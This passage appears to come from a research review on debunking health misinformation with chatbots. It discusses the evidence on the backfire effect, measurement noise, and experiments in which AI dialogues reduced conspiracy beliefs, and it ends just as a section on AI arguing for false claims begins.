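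The comparison with reading should therefore give the same result as before, but p fell from 0.07 to 0.004, probably because the team excluded different outliers or used a different form of the test. The ranking also depends on the starting point used to measure the change. From the beginning of the lesson to the end, certainty fell by 0.54 points with reading and 1.35 points with Forty.

A study this small can detect only fairly large differences. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two methods that the same people try, it must be at least:

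2.8 / √61 ≈ 0.36 standard deviations

Two decent methods could plausibly differ by 0.1, and detecting that difference would take (2.8 / 0.1)² = 784 people. The trial's participants also already held the true belief and read the hostile essay right after the lesson, so we can't use the trial to predict what a chatbot would do for someone who has believed a myth for years.

Debunking by chatbot may not prepare people for the next false claim. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026) found that conversations with AI lowered belief in misinformation but did not make people better at judging it for themselves.

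### Asking or answering

A chatbot can respond to the reason a person gives, which should help, because Stasielowicz found larger effects when the arguments addressed the same beliefs that the questionnaire measured. Conversation does not always help, though. Meyer and colleagues cite a chatbot on genetically modified food that persuaded people no better than a list of the same arguments. A later section covers which parts of an AI dialogue persuade people.

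If the person hasn't given a reason, the chatbot must choose between answering at once and asking first. An immediate answer may miss the real worry, but every question uses up some of the person's patience. Song, Anik and colleagues (2026), in *Ask or Answer*, turn the choice into a rule. At each turn their system compares the quality of the correction it could give now, R, with the quality it expects to reach if it asks another question, R_future. It asks only if:

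R_future − R > c × n

Here n is the number of questions asked so far and c is the penalty for each, set at 0.01 on a quality scale from 0 to 1. After three questions, the chatbot should ask a fourth only if it expects an improvement of more than 0.03. The mother in the example has already mentioned her friend's son, so the chatbot can answer straight away. If she had written only "MMR causes autism", a question would help more.

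After a penalty for asking questions, the system scored between 0.71 and 0.73 across three sets of health misinformation and three language models. Answering immediately scored 0.53 to 0.64 and asking a fixed number of questions scored 0.68 to 0.72, so most of the improvement came from asking any questions at all.

This experiment didn't test whether the replies change real believers' minds, however. An LLM played the users, and another LLM scored how well each reply suited the user it had been told about. A judge that rewards tailoring will favour a system that asks questions first, whether or not the replies persuade anyone. With one of the language models and one dataset, the new system also made factual errors in 14% of replies, against 1% for the fixed questions. People who compared the two methods preferred the new system about 80% of the time. The exception was a firm believer, the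 kind of person a debunking chatbot most needs to reach. This person had basic health literacy and found the fixed-question replies less confrontational and less reliant on official authority.

A political scientist quoted in *The Phase Model of Misinformation Interventions* (2025) recommends asking people where their information comes from instead of confronting them. Meyer and colleagues tested a chatbot that only asked questions and was instructed not to state facts. It asked conspiracy believers how they had come to their belief, what reservations they had and how they would view contrary evidence. Two other groups of believers wrote down either their reasons for the belief or their reservations about it. Belief fell in all three groups, with no significant difference between any two.

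Participants qualified only if they rated the belief at 6 or more out of 10, and there was no comparison group without a task, so low test-retest reliability could account for some of the fall. Belief in ordinary statements, such as the claim that spicy food is good for the metabolism, fell about as much when people listed their reservations. If the effect is real, questioning a belief seems to weaken confidence in it whether or not it is false.

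One published conversation is about the claim that the US drug regulator hides natural cures for cancer. Late in the chat, the participant said they had trusted health care until a doctor gave them a medicine that would have killed them if they hadn't sought a second opinion. The chatbot's questions may have uncovered the real reason for the distrust, but it could only ask questions, so it summarised the conversation and said goodbye.

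Asking people why they believe something may also strengthen the belief. In *Debunking*, misinformation persisted more when people had generated reasons in support of it. The 2023 supplement includes a 1980 experiment by Anderson, Lepper and Ross, who gave participants false evidence about whether risk-takers make good firefighters and later told them it was invented. The false belief persisted by 2.24 standard deviations among those who had written an explanation for it, and by 1.18 among those who hadn't. Each comparison had only 30 people. Still, it looks safer for a chatbot to ask "What worries you most about the vaccine?" than "Why do you think it causes autism?"

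### A weak and a strong reply

Suppose the mother opens with the autism claim and the story of her friend's son. A weak reply would be:

> That is a myth. Vaccines are safe and effective. Without them your son could catch a deadly disease, so please speak to your doctor.

It labels the claim false without offering another explanation, makes a general statement that doesn't mention autism, and then tries to frighten her. It ignores her friend's son. A stronger reply would be:

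> I'm sorry about your friend's son, and I can see why the injection looked like the cause. The MMR vaccine does not cause autism. Researchers in Denmark followed more than 650,000 children and found that autism was no more common among those who had the vaccine. Children are due the first dose at 12 to 15 months, around the age when many parents begin to notice signs of autism, so some will show signs soon after the vaccine by coincidence. Does what happened to him worry you most, or is it something else?

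| Sentence | What it does | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| "I'm sorry…" | Acknowledges her worry and takes up her own reason | Fasce and colleagues' interviews, which mixed empathy with rebuttal; Stasielowicz on matching the specific belief |
| "The MMR vaccine…" | Says plainly that the claim is false | Brashier and colleagues' labels |
| "Researchers in Denmark…" | Gives checkable detail | *Debunking*, Chan and Albarracín, and Stasielowicz |
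| "The first dose…" | Supplies another explanation | Johnson and Seifert; Walter and Murphy |
| "Many of those children…" | Exposes the faulty reasoning | Schmid and Betsch |
| "Is it what happened…" | Finds out whether there is another worry | Song and colleagues, with simulated users only |

These findings come from separate experiments, so the strategies might work less well together than they did separately. If the reply is too long, the sentence about timing should stay and the sentence about walking should be cut first, because Schmid and Betsch found no clear gain from exposing a misleading technique as well as giving the facts.

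### The strategies ranked by strength of evidence

The first three strategies are well replicated. The next two have support, but their effects depend more on the setting, and the two after that are only plausible.

1. Telling people that a claim is false and why. Several meta-analyses agree that this lowers belief.
2. Supplying an alternative explanation, which has support from laboratory stories and from studies of conspiracy beliefs.
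3. Answering the specific claim in checkable detail, although extra length doesn't always help.
4. Exposing the misleading technique, which works about as well as giving the facts.
5. Prebunking, for people who don't yet believe the claim.
6. Showing empathy, which researchers have mostly tested together with other strategies.
7. Asking a question before answering, which has done well with simulated users. Asking questions without ever answering ranks lower, since it has not beaten a writing exercise.

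Putting the fact before the myth makes little difference, and self-affirmation has inconsistent effects. Fear appeals rank last because one increased the belief that a chatbot would be trying to correct.

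## How the backfire effect debate was settled

The larger, more recent experiments on corrections found that correcting a myth usually lowers belief in it, even under conditions that should favour a backfire effect. For much of the 2010s, writers of health leaflets had reason to fear the opposite, because several earlier experiments seemed to show that corrections strengthened belief. Some guidelines told writers not to repeat a myth even to deny it. Under that advice, a chatbot answering a mother who says the MMR vaccine causes autism should avoid the word "autism" and talk about the benefits of vaccines instead. Part of the earlier evidence probably came from questions that people answered inconsistently.

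### Two ways a correction might backfire

Psychologists have proposed two mechanisms, which predict backfire in different people and at different times.

In the *worldview backfire effect*, a correction threatens a person by contradicting something she cares about, so she thinks of arguments against the correction and ends up with more reasons for her belief than she had before. This should happen mainly to people who hold the belief strongly or consider it important, while people with no stake in the claim should accept the correction.

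The *familiarity backfire effect* would arise because a correction repeats the claim it denies. The sentence "The MMR vaccine does not cause autism" mentions the vaccine and autism together again, which may be enough to trigger the illusory truth effect. This could affect anyone, whatever their views. It should get worse over time, because people forget the details of a correction sooner than they lose the sense of having heard the claim. It should be strongest for corrections that offer no explanation and for claims that are new to the reader, since a claim everyone knows can hardly become more familiar.

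If corrections backfire because they threaten people's worldviews, a chatbot should hesitate to contradict committed opponents of vaccines, but if they backfire because repeating a myth makes it more familiar, the chatbot should avoid naming the myth to anyone.

### The studies that made the case

The backfire effect became famous through Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler's 2010 article *When Corrections Fail*. They ran five experiments in 2005 and 2006 with undergraduates at a Catholic university in the American Midwest. Participants read a mock news article in which a politician made a dubious claim, and some versions also included a passage debunking it. In the best-known experiment, described in *Nudges in a post-truth world*, the article quoted President Bush implying that Iraq had possessed weapons of mass destruction when the United States invaded in 2003, and the correction cited an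 official report that found no stockpiles of them. Conservatives who read the correction agreed more strongly than those who didn't that Iraq had had the weapons.

Nyhan and Reifler found a backfire effect in two of the five experiments, and only among people already inclined to believe the claim. As Swire, Berinsky and colleagues point out in *Processing political misinformation* (2017), the Iraq result did not recur in 2006, when the correction made conservatives' beliefs more accurate. Nyhan and Reifler suggested that the war had become less important to conservatives by then. That would fit the worldview account, but the 2005 result could also have been due to chance.

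A 2014 experiment by Nyhan and colleagues seemed to show the backfire effect with vaccines. The team had predicted that correcting the claim that vaccines cause autism would raise belief in it among the parents least favourable to vaccines. Belief fell instead, with no reliable difference between groups of parents, but the least favourable parents became less likely to say they would vaccinate. The team called this a "potentially dangerous backfire effect", which stretches the term because belief in the false claim did not rise. The media still reacted with "considerable alarm", according to the Cultural Cognition Project's *A nice empirical study of vaccine risk communication*.

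The early evidence that corrections backfire by making myths more familiar was weaker. The most cited experiment is an unpublished 2007 study by Skurnik and colleagues. People who read a "myths vs. facts" flyer about the flu vaccine misremembered some myths as facts half an hour later, and were less favourable to the vaccine than people who had not seen the flyer.

A published experiment, *Misinformation lingers in memory* (Pluviano, Watt and Della Sala, 2017), then appeared to confirm it. The researchers divided 120 students in Edinburgh and Naples into four groups. One group read a booklet that set ten vaccine myths beside the facts, a second saw tables comparing the risks of the diseases with those of the vaccine, a third saw photographs of sick children, and a control group read about patient safety. Immediately afterwards and again a week later, the students answered three questions,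 one about autism, one about side effects and one about whether they intended to vaccinate a future child.

At first, the booklet's readers did not differ detectably from the control group in their belief that vaccines cause autism. A week later, their average belief rating had risen 1.13 points on a five-point scale, to 0.8 points above the control group's. They were also less willing to vaccinate. Pluviano and colleagues concluded that the facts had faded from memory while the myths still felt familiar. In 2019 they reported a similar result with 60 parents.

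The size of the effect is a reason to doubt it. The standard deviation of the students' answers after a week was 0.93 points, so a gap of 0.8 is a d of about 0.86. In Ye and colleagues' meta-analysis, repeating a statement raised its perceived truth by only 0.37, and those experiments usually did not tell people that the statement was false. It is hard to see how a myth printed beside its rebuttal could gain more than twice as much from familiarity. The groups were also small. With 30 people in each, a difference counts as statistically significant only if it is at least:

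2 × √(2 / 30) ≈ 0.52 standard deviations

Only large estimated effects can therefore reach statistical significance in an experiment of this size, and if the true effect is small or absent, any significant result greatly exaggerates it.

### The tests that failed to find it

Wood and Porter ran the largest test of the worldview account in *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (2017, published in a journal in 2019). In five experiments with more than 10,100 people, they corrected misleading claims on 52 issues, deliberately choosing polarised ones. They found that no correction triggered backfire. According to Mind Hacks' *the backfire effect is elusive* (2018), the corrections made beliefs significantly more accurate on 85% of the issues among liberals, 96% among moderates and 83% among conservatives.

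An earlier draft, which Poynter (2016) reported on, covered 36 issues and 8,100 people and found one backfire effect, on the claim about weapons in Iraq. The effect disappeared when the same correction was worded more simply, so conservatives' commitment to the war probably doesn't explain all of it.

Nyhan and Reifler then ran an experiment with Wood and Porter that corrected a statement by Donald Trump about crime. The correction reduced the misperception whichever candidate people supported. Swire and colleagues also corrected statements by Trump in two experiments, and in both, belief in the statements stayed below its starting level.

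These were mostly political claims, so the vaccine results needed separate tests. Kathryn Haglin repeated an experiment by Nyhan and Reifler on the myth that the flu vaccine can cause flu. Her 2017 replication, described in PoliSciData's *Why the 'Backfire Effect' on Flu Vaccines Might Not Hold*, did not find a backfire effect.

The closest test of the Edinburgh and Naples result came from Ecker, Sharkey and Swire-Thompson (2023), in *Correcting vaccine misinformation*. They analysed answers from 380 people in the UK, about 76 per group, and used the original materials and the same seven-day delay. They made several changes that would help to reveal a backfire effect if there was one:

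- They added a fifth group, who saw the ten myths labelled as myths but no facts. This is the weakest correction possible, so familiarity should do the most harm here.
- They asked seven questions about each outcome, including the original one.
- They measured beliefs before the corrections as well as after them. Pluviano and colleagues had also done this, but had not used those answers in their analysis.

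No group, including the one shown only myths, ended up with higher belief than the control group or than its own starting level. The booklet of myths and facts was the only material that clearly outperformed the control, reducing both belief in the autism claim and worry about side effects. Ecker and colleagues also found no backfire among parents, among the third of participants most hostile to vaccines, or when they analysed only the original questions. FORRT's *Misinformation lingers in memory*, an entry in an online catalogue of replications, lists this as the only replication of the 2017 study and records it as a failed one.

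The photographs of sick children did not increase belief in the autism claim this time, which weakens the evidence that fear appeals do harm. The photographs still had no detectable benefit.

The two experiments differ in setting as well as size. Pluviano and colleagues collected their data in 2016, partly in Italy, where distrust of vaccines was relatively high and the government made childhood vaccination compulsory the following year. Their booklet may have provoked people who already distrusted vaccines. That would be a worldview effect, which is not a reason to avoid repeating a myth. This explanation does not fit the 2023 result for the most hostile third very well, though that group was small.

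Some other supposed familiarity effects are cases of forgetting. If belief falls from 60 to 40 after a correction and climbs back to 55 in a month, the correction has partly worn off but has not backfired.

### Claims the reader has never heard

Defenders of the familiarity account replied that most tests had used myths people already knew, and that the danger lies in corrections that introduce people to a false claim. Autry and Duarte (2021) told people reading a story that a car was not blue, though nobody had mentioned its colour. These readers were later more likely to treat the car as blue than readers who had learned nothing about its colour. The result came from a single story, and the effect was no longer significant in a second experiment with more stories.

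In *Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections*, Prike, Blackley and colleagues (2023) thought that the strangeness of the sentence might explain it. People usually deny something only if there was some reason to think it true, so a reader who meets an unprompted "the car was not blue" may look for that reason. The researchers wrote more natural reports. In one, a football club leaves out its star player, and the chairman says a failed drug test was not the reason. Only some readers had seen the drug rumour earlier in the report.

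In the first experiment, with 276 people, the denial did not significantly increase references to drugs among readers who had never seen the rumour. The second experiment had 604 people and used rating scales. Immediately after reading, the denial made people less inclined to blame the false cause, even if they had never seen the rumour. After a week it made no difference. The team calculated that the results at that point were about 12 times as likely if the denial had no effect as if it had one.

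The third experiment is the most relevant to chatbot designers. It used reports in which people had reason to distrust the correction, such as a city spokesperson denying that a new stadium had caused a budget deficit. When people answered in their own words, the denial increased references to the stadium. One wrote that "it is probably due to the sports arena" because officials had said it wasn't. On rating scales, the same people showed no backfire effect.

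Open-ended answers are a doubtful measure here because few people mention a stadium unless they have read about one. The control group therefore scores close to zero, and the group that read about one can only score higher. The written answer is still a reasonable inference, because a denial can be evidence that a claim is true if the speaker has something to hide.

### How inconsistent answers look like backfire

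Suppose a correction lowers everyone's belief by 10 points on a scale from 0 to 100. Some people will still give a higher rating afterwards, because answers to the same question vary from one occasion to the next. If test-retest reliability were 1, everyone would keep the same position relative to everyone else.

Suppose also that the standard deviation is 25 points and the reliability is 0.6. Then 60% of the variance in the answers reflects stable differences between people, and 40% is noise. A change score subtracts one noisy answer from another, so it contains the noise of both:

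25 × √(2 × (1 − 0.6)) = 25 × √0.8 ≈ 22 points

If the noise follows a bell curve, a belief that truly fell by 10 points will appear to have risen whenever the noise exceeds +10. That threshold is 10 / 22.4 = 0.45 standard deviations above the average, and about 33% of a bell curve lies above it. So even if the correction lowered every participant's belief by 10 points, about a third of them would appear to have become more convinced.

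The next table shows the same calculation for other reliabilities. The last column includes only rises of at least 20 points, which require noise above +30.

| Reliability | Noise in the change score | Appear to rise at all | Appear to rise by 20 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 11 points | 19% | 0.4% |
| 0.6 | 22 points | 33% | 9% |
| 0.3 | 30 points | 37% | 16% |

The less reliable the question, the more backfire researchers will seem to find, even though the correction works equally well in every row.

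Swire-Thompson, Miklaucic and colleagues (2022), in *The Backfire Effect After Correcting Misinformation Is Strongly Associated With Reliability*, looked for this pattern in real answers. In two experiments, with 388 and 532 people, participants rated 21 false claims from 0 to 10. About half of the participants then saw a correction of each claim, and everyone rated the claims again three weeks later. The researchers used the group without corrections as a control and to measure how reliable each question was. They counted a rating as higher only if it rose by at least 2 points, because a 1-point change might mean that someone was hesitating between two numbers.

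In the first experiment, ratings rose in 12.65% of cases among people who had seen corrections and in 24.03% among people who hadn't. In the second, the figures were about 14% and 25%. (The article's text reverses these two figures, but its statistical test and conclusion only make sense in this order.) Corrections therefore roughly halved the share of people whose belief rose. A researcher who looked only at the corrected group in the first experiment would have concluded that corrections backfire for one person in eight.

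The simple model above gives a similar ratio. With a reliability of 0.6, belief should appear to rise by 20 points or more in 9% of corrected people, compared with 19% of people whose belief hasn't changed.

Apparent backfire rates varied widely between claims, from 5% to 32% in the first experiment. Claims with lower reliability seemed to backfire more often, with a correlation between reliability and apparent backfire rate of −0.61 in the first experiment and −0.73 in the second. Reliability therefore accounted for 37% and 53% of the variation in these rates. Both figures are uncertain because there were only 21 claims, but two separate groups of participants produced the same pattern.

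The worldview account's predictions failed in the same data. People's beliefs were no more likely to rise on claims they considered important. The account also predicts more backfires on claims that people believed strongly at the start, but these claims had fewer apparent backfires, significantly so in the second experiment. Noise explains this easily, since a belief rating that starts near zero has little room to move except upwards.

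The familiarity account had slightly more support. Less familiar claims had more apparent backfires, but people's answers about them were also less consistent. Once Swire-Thompson and colleagues accounted for reliability, novelty explained nothing extra in the first experiment and about 7% of the differences in the second. A typical unfamiliar claim was that Marmite, a British yeast spread, consists mainly of meat. Most Americans have no opinion about Marmite, so they guess both times when asked three weeks apart.

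Noise cannot explain everything, because it tends to cancel out when researchers compare the averages of two large groups. It matters more in small groups and subgroups, where chance can still produce a sizeable gap. As far as Swire-Thompson and colleagues know, every worldview backfire effect on record comes from an analysis of a subgroup, and the subgroups differ from study to study. If a correction had no effect at all and researchers tested it separately in five subgroups, the chance of at least one "significant" backfire would be about 12%:

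1 − 0.975⁵ ≈ 0.12

An earlier review by three of the same researchers also suggests that backfire effects are linked to unreliable measures. It covered 72 measures from 31 studies. Half of the measures relied on a single question, which is usually less reliable than several questions combined, and these measures produced 81% of the reported backfire effects.

### What the remaining defenders can argue

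Some researchers still think backfire is real, as Norbert Schwarz and Madeline Jalbert did in 2020. They can argue that both proposed mechanisms rest on well-established findings and presumably operate in every correction. The experiments show that the correction usually outweighs these mechanisms, but they leave open whether it still would if the correction were unusually weak or the belief unusually strong.

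The best argument for the backfire effect is that the experiments may have missed the people most likely to show it. Most participants are students or people paid to answer online surveys. Swire-Thompson and colleagues did not seek out committed conspiracy believers, and the British participants in the 2023 vaccine experiment were not very sceptical on average. A parent who belongs to an anti-vaccine group and has lost friends over it might respond differently. However, the studies that reported backfire used similarly ordinary samples, so they don't provide better evidence about committed believers.

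The effect of distrust has more support. Prike and colleagues' result was mixed, but the source they tested was a city spokesperson who was only mildly suspect, and they think a notoriously untrustworthy source could produce a more robust effect. The mother in the example already thinks that drug companies pay for the research. If she thinks they also pay for the chatbot, she may take its denials as confirmation of the claims it denies.

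### What is settled

In *Why "backfire effects" do not explain the durability of political misperceptions*, Nyhan (2021) revised the conclusion that others had drawn from his work. He judged backfire effects "extremely rare in practice" and wrote that corrections usually make beliefs at least somewhat more accurate. Part of the confusion came from news coverage that went further than the 2010 article, such as an ABC News summary saying it showed that people ignore or twist any fact that contradicts their beliefs. The misunderstanding has lasted, and the Logic of Science blog post *Is the "backfire effect" real?* (2026) was still explaining that researchers had only ever reported the effect for certain groups and topics.

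Nyhan instead thinks myths survive because corrections wear off, politicians and media keep repeating the claims, and most believers never see a correction. In the weeks before the 2016 US election, only 3% of people who read a fact-checked article on an untrustworthy website also read the fact-check. Believers who bring their claims to a debunking chatbot do see a correction.

Researchers on both sides can therefore accept that correcting people does not generally backfire. Whether it does in rare cases remains open, because no experiment can rule it out for every combination of person, claim and source.

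The fall in intention in the 2014 experiment is harder to dismiss, because belief fell at the same time and noise in the belief question can't explain it. Among the least favourable parents, the odds of giving a more willing answer were 0.36 times those in the control group. A standard conversion turns that into d:

ln(0.36) × √3 / π ≈ −0.56

The plausible range runs from about −0.25 to −0.89. Ecker and colleagues found no such fall in 2023, even in the most hostile third of their participants. But that third contained only about 25 people per group, so to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference, the difference would have to be at least:

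2.8 × √(2 / 25) ≈ 0.79

Their experiment could easily have missed a drop as large as the one in 2014. The original result may still be a fluke, since it comes from one subgroup of one study. Until someone repeats the study with several hundred hesitant parents, a health service should treat the backfire effect as an unresolved risk.

It is also unclear whether corrections reduce trust in the corrector. Nyhan cites experiments in which people updated a belief but then said they distrusted the information. The mother might accept that the vaccine doesn't cause autism, but resent how the chatbot told her and never consult it about vaccines again. Researchers who asked her only about autism would count that correction as a success.

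The chatbot need not avoid naming or correcting a myth for fear of backfire, and this prediction is fairly firm. The mother has raised the autism claim herself, so repeating it once in the answer will hardly make it more familiar to her. The chatbot also has to mention autism to explain why its signs often appear soon after the first dose. There is less reason to correct myths she hasn't mentioned. In Prike and colleagues' second experiment, such corrections did no harm but had no benefit a week later.

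In any chatbot trial, some users will rate the false claim higher after the conversation than before it. Based on the evidence, their share should be smaller than in a control group that talked to the chatbot about something else. If the ratings have a reliability of 0.6 and belief truly falls by 10 points, about a third of the users who received the correction would rate the claim higher, compared with about half of the controls. If only the first figure were published, the chatbot would appear to have made a third of its users more convinced of the claim.

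## Why conversations with AI change beliefs, for better or worse

In experiments, a short conversation with an AI lowers belief in a conspiracy theory by about a fifth on average. Researchers have changed one feature of the conversation at a time, and the effect shrank substantially only when the AI stopped giving facts and arguments. An AI can also use facts and arguments to make people believe something false, which is a risk when a chatbot gives a wrong answer or goes along with a user's mistake.

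Most of this research is about conspiracy theories, though researchers have since run similar trials on vaccines. The two subjects overlap, since a mother who thinks drug companies pay for the studies that find the MMR vaccine safe already believes part of a conspiracy theory.

### The 2024 experiment

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, had about 2,000 American believers talk to GPT-4 Turbo, an LLM made by OpenAI. Everyone went through the same steps:

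1. The participant described a conspiracy theory that they found credible, then the evidence or events that had led them to believe it.
2. The LLM condensed this into a one-sentence statement.
3. The participant rated the statement from 0 (definitely false) through 50 (uncertain) to 100 (definitely true). The analysis left out anyone who gave it less than 50.
4. A random draw gave 60% of participants a conversation about their theory. The others chatted with the AI about the American medical system, firefighters, or cats and dogs.
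5. In the debunking conversations, the LLM received the participant's theory, reasons and rating, with an instruction to "very effectively persuade" them to give up the belief. It replied to their reasons, and three rounds of conversation followed. The whole exchange took 8.4 minutes on average.
6. The participant rated the same statement again.

In the first of two studies, belief fell by 16.8 points more after the debunking conversation than after the unrelated chat (interval 13.8 to 19.7). In the second, the gap was 12.3 points. The headline figure of 20% is a share of the starting belief. Ratings in the first study fell by 21.4% with debunking and by 1.0% without it, so the average starting belief was roughly:

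16.8 / (0.214 − 0.010) ≈ 82

The average believer's rating fell from about 82 to about 65, which still leans towards "true". About 27% ended below 50, compared with 2% after the unrelated chat.

The effect sizes, d = 1.15 and d = 0.79, are far above the 0.39 that Chan and Albarracín estimated for science misinformation in 2025, after correcting their data and separating the correction effect from persistence. Part of the gap comes from including only believers, whose answers vary less. The published figures imply a standard deviation of about 15 points. If it were 25, the same drops in belief would give d = 0.67 and d = 0.49.

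In the first study, participants' belief did not change significantly between the end of the conversation and the follow-ups ten days and two months later. About 14% of participants did not complete the follow-up, but the gap between the groups would still be 12.7 points if all of them had returned to their original belief. Belief in 15 other conspiracy theories, most of which the AI had not discussed, also fell, by about 3 points.

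The conversation reduced belief less among people who called the theory extremely important to their view of the world. Their belief fell by 5.8 points more than the control group's, with an interval from 0.3 to 11.4. A parent who has organised her social life around refusing vaccines may respond more like them than like the average participant. People who already trusted AI changed their minds more. For theories about the COVID-19 pandemic, the closest topic to vaccines, the effect was 11.8 points.

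A professional fact-checker examined 128 claims the AI made in a sample of conversations and rated 127 true and one misleading. About 25 participants (1.2%) had named a conspiracy that really happened, such as MK Ultra, the CIA's secret programme of mind-control experiments. Their belief did not fall, which suggests that the AI did not simply talk people out of whatever they believed, although the group was small.

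### The errors in its data

In June 2026 *Science* issued an expression of concern about the paper. Journals use these notices to warn readers of a problem while they investigate it. Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* says that the published analysis did not screen participants as the paper described, and that an error in merging code had added extra rows to the public dataset. The three researchers found these faults after learning that some of their published values were hard to reproduce, and they reported them to the journal. Costello told Retraction Watch, in *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, that "none of the findings or conclusions will change."

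On 29 September 2026 the team added corrected files to *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, the paper's public archive. After the corrected screening, 748 people remain in the first study and 1,346 in the second. Of these 2,094, the main analysis includes the 2,044 who gave both ratings, down from the 2,190 participants in the original abstract. The fall in belief is still about 20% and present after two months. The more detailed figures above come from the 2024 version, so some may have shifted slightly.

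*Science* did not appear to have published its own correction by early December 2026. It probably will, because the team's full correction package includes replacement supplementary materials.

The people who made the errors also did the reanalysis, so results from elsewhere matter more than usual. Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the result in two independent experiments at Dartmouth College, though the article gives no figures. He also said journals should rerun analyses from the data and code before accepting papers. *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories* reports a preregistered experiment with 1,224 people who endorsed such a theory, using a different company's model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Belief fell substantially compared with the control groups.

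The team also opened its chatbot to the public on a website, debunkbot.com. In *Debunkbot Analysis*, Dollman (2025) examined visitors who finished a conversation and allowed researchers to use their data. About 61% became less certain of their theory, 23% did not change and 17% became more certain. The 17% is weak evidence of a backfire effect, because the website had no control group to show how many ratings would have risen anyway. The visitors were also mostly white, highly educated Democrats, and most people who opened the site never completed a conversation.

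### Changing one feature at a time

These conversations may work so well because an LLM can answer the particular evidence a believer has in mind for almost any conspiracy theory, which few human debunkers could do. People might instead defer to a machine because they think it is neutral, or they might become less defensive in a patient and friendly exchange.

The way belief was measured could also explain part of the change. Participants explained their evidence just before the first rating, which might have affected it. The statement they rated often included that evidence, so someone could concede a detail, give a lower rating and still believe the theory.

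Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, tested these explanations with 1,290 conspiracy believers. One group had nearly the same conversation as in the 2024 study, this time with GPT-4, and the other seven groups each had a version with one change.

| What the researchers changed | People | Fall in belief |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 333 | The baseline |
| The AI informs people and does not try to persuade them | 127 | Held up |
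| The AI keeps its replies as short as it can, which halves their length | 137 | Held up |
| Participants know in advance that the AI will try to change their minds | 132 | Held up |
| Participants see the exchange as a debate | 131 | Held up |
| The rated statement omits the participant's own evidence | 164 | Held up |
| Participants rate their belief before they describe their evidence | 137 | Held up |
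| The AI tries to persuade without evidence, counterarguments or reasoning | 129 | Much smaller |

The effect "held up" only in a loose sense. The team had calculated that 150 people in each altered group would give it an 80% chance of detecting a halving of the effect, but six of the seven groups ended up smaller than that. The team could easily have missed a change that removed a quarter of the effect.

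The AI that could not use evidence still told participants that their theory was false, so it offered a retraction without a refutation. Its weak effect agrees with the older finding that explanations work better than bare denials. An earlier version of *Just the Facts*, with 1,297 participants, reported no effect in this group, whereas the new version describes the effect as substantially reduced. Part of the reduction might also come from the oddness of the conversation, since a chatbot that insists a claim is false without saying why may seem evasive.

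The team also had an LLM rate each conversation for 16 methods of persuasion. Belief fell further in conversations with more factual argument. Rapport, storytelling and appeals to empathy had no such link. This is a correlation, and open-minded participants may have asked questions that invited factual answers. Still, it suggests that in the stronger reply to the mother, "I'm sorry about your friend's son" does less to change her belief than the sentence about when children get the first dose. The apology might still keep her from closing the chat, but these experiments can't show that because their participants were paid to finish.

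Belief also fell after people talked to a chatbot that Meyer and colleagues built only to ask questions, but the study had no untreated control group, so the result is a weak counterexample.

A second experiment used a newer model, GPT-5.2, and 903 people. Some had the usual conversation, some received a single message that the AI had written in answer to their stated reasons, and some chatted about an unrelated topic. The single message also reduced belief, so the back-and-forth is not essential. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between the 364 people who got the message and the 336 who had the conversation, the difference would have to be at least:

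2.8 × √(1/364 + 1/336) ≈ 0.21 standard deviations

The conversation could therefore be slightly better. Even so, a chatbot that has read the mother's story about her friend's son could do most of the correcting in its first reply, and that reply can probably be short. Most of the messages Dollman examined were longer than 400 words, and he found their tone a little patronising. When he argued that COVID-19 came from a laboratory, the chatbot kept reacting to his points. It gave its most convincing answer only when he asked for the single most damaging piece of evidence against the theory.

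If the arguments are what change beliefs, a person who knew as much as the AI should be able to persuade people just as well. *Just the Facts* suggests this is true, and another experiment, *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, found that the conversations reduce these beliefs even when participants think the AI is human.

### Theories about recent events

An LLM can debunk conspiracy theories about the moon landing because people have spent decades collecting the evidence, but it has much less evidence to use in the first week of a crisis. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments on this problem, one after the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 and one after the assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Within 11 days of each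 event, the researchers recruited people with conspiratorial views about it, 472 for the first experiment and 1,042 for the second.

Some participants in this study had the debunking conversation, some had an unrelated chat, and others read a standard list of the facts then known about the event. This third condition makes the study especially useful for predicting what chatbots can add to a leaflet.

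| Event | Conversation compared with unrelated chat | Conversation compared with fact list |
|---|---|---|
| Trump, 2024 | 7.0 points lower | 5.6 points lower |
| Kirk, 2025 | 7.5 points lower | 6.5 points lower |

By subtraction, the list alone lowered belief by only 1.0 to 1.4 points. It was a weak active comparator because it described what had happened without addressing anyone's theory. An official leaflet that addresses the autism claim directly should do better. But facts alone did little when nobody connected them to the reader's reasons, which helps explain why a single tailored message can work when a general fact sheet does not.

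The conversations had about half the effect of those in 2024. After the assassination attempt on Trump, when investigators knew almost nothing about the gunman's motives, the AI relied less on evidence and reasoning than it did with older theories. It more often urged caution while the facts were unclear, asked questions that invited reflection, and recommended credible sources. After Kirk's death, when more was known, it argued much as it does against older theories. The effect was nearly the same both times, so pointing out how little anyone knows can apparently make up for some missing evidence. A chatbot would need to acknowledge the same kind of uncertainty when responding to a rumour about a new outbreak or a newly approved vaccine.

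After the assassination attempt on Trump, belief in a fixed statement that there was a cover-up or conspiracy also fell by 7.0 points. The effect size was smaller than for the theories participants had described themselves (d = 0.27 compared with 0.38) because answers to the fixed statement varied more.

It is less clear whether the conversations protect people against the next rumour. Two months after the first experiment, a second gunman was found near Trump. Participants who had gone through the debunking conversation had about half the odds of believing that the truth about this incident would stay hidden. The equivalent test after Kirk's death, about a shooting at a church in Michigan, found no difference (0.5 points, with an interval from 3.3 lower to 2.4 higher). The null result deserves more weight because the team registered its plan in advance for the Kirk experiment but not for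 the Trump one. An earlier version of the paper also reported a different Trump sample, of 789 participants.

### When the AI argues for the false claim

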